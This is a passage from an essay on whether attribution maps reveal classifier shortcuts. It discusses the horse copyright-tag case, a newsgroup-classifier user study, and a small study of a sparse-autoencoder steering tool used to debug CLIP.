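Defenders of attribution maps can accept most of this. They reply that a map is meant to suggest what a classifier might be relying on, which other tests should then check. In the horse pictures, for example, the map drew attention to the copyright tag, and painting out the tag confirmed the shortcut. People who already suspect a particular shortcut can also use maps more effectively. *Post hoc Explanations* recommends choosing pictures that contain the suspected signal and making the maps for the class associated with it.

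Explanations may also help people choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from two versions of their newsgroup classifier to people without machine learning expertise. One version had learned from the original posts, and the other from posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original version was more accurate on held-back posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants correctly chose the cleaned version as the one that would do better in the real world. This task is easier than judging a photograph, because a highlighted word like "Posting" is plainly irrelevant to religion and the participants had a second model for comparison.

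Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, whose team includes two of the horse study's researchers, built a tool for testing what an attribution map suggests. Their 2026 paper, *From Attribution to Action: A Human-Centered Application of Activation Steering*, describes interviews with eight machine learning researchers and engineers who used the tool to debug CLIP. In one task, text in the picture caused a wrong answer. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status.

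The tool doesn't highlight regions of the picture. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's internal representation into components, such as one for text or one for "woman", and ranks them by their contribution to the answer. At first, the participants could only inspect this ranking. Then they got a slider for each component, which changes its activation $a_j$ to

$$a_j' = a_j(1 + m_j)$$

Setting $m_j = -1$ switches the component off and $m_j = 1$ doubles it. If switching off the text component corrects the answer, the text was probably causing the error.

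Before they had the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because these seemed plausible. One said, "It was very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction." Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. All eight corrected both errors, although one fixed the text problem by trial and error without identifying it. Three pointed out that correcting one picture doesn't show that the same change would work on others.

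The study is small, and the participants always had the sliders second, so practice may account for some of the change. The problems were also easy to guess from the pictures. The study does show that experts will test an explanation when they have a quick way to do so, which people reading a heatmap in a paper usually lack.

The defenders' reply works well when a map highlights the water, because the reader then has a possible shortcut to test, but less well when it highlights the sail, unless the reader tests that too. In the earlier made-up example with a false-alarm rate of 0.6, four in ten classifiers whose maps highlight the sail don't rely on it. A reviewer who tested only the classifiers with suspicious maps would miss all of these. Testing ten randomly chosen classifiers with reassuring maps would almost certainly expose the problem.
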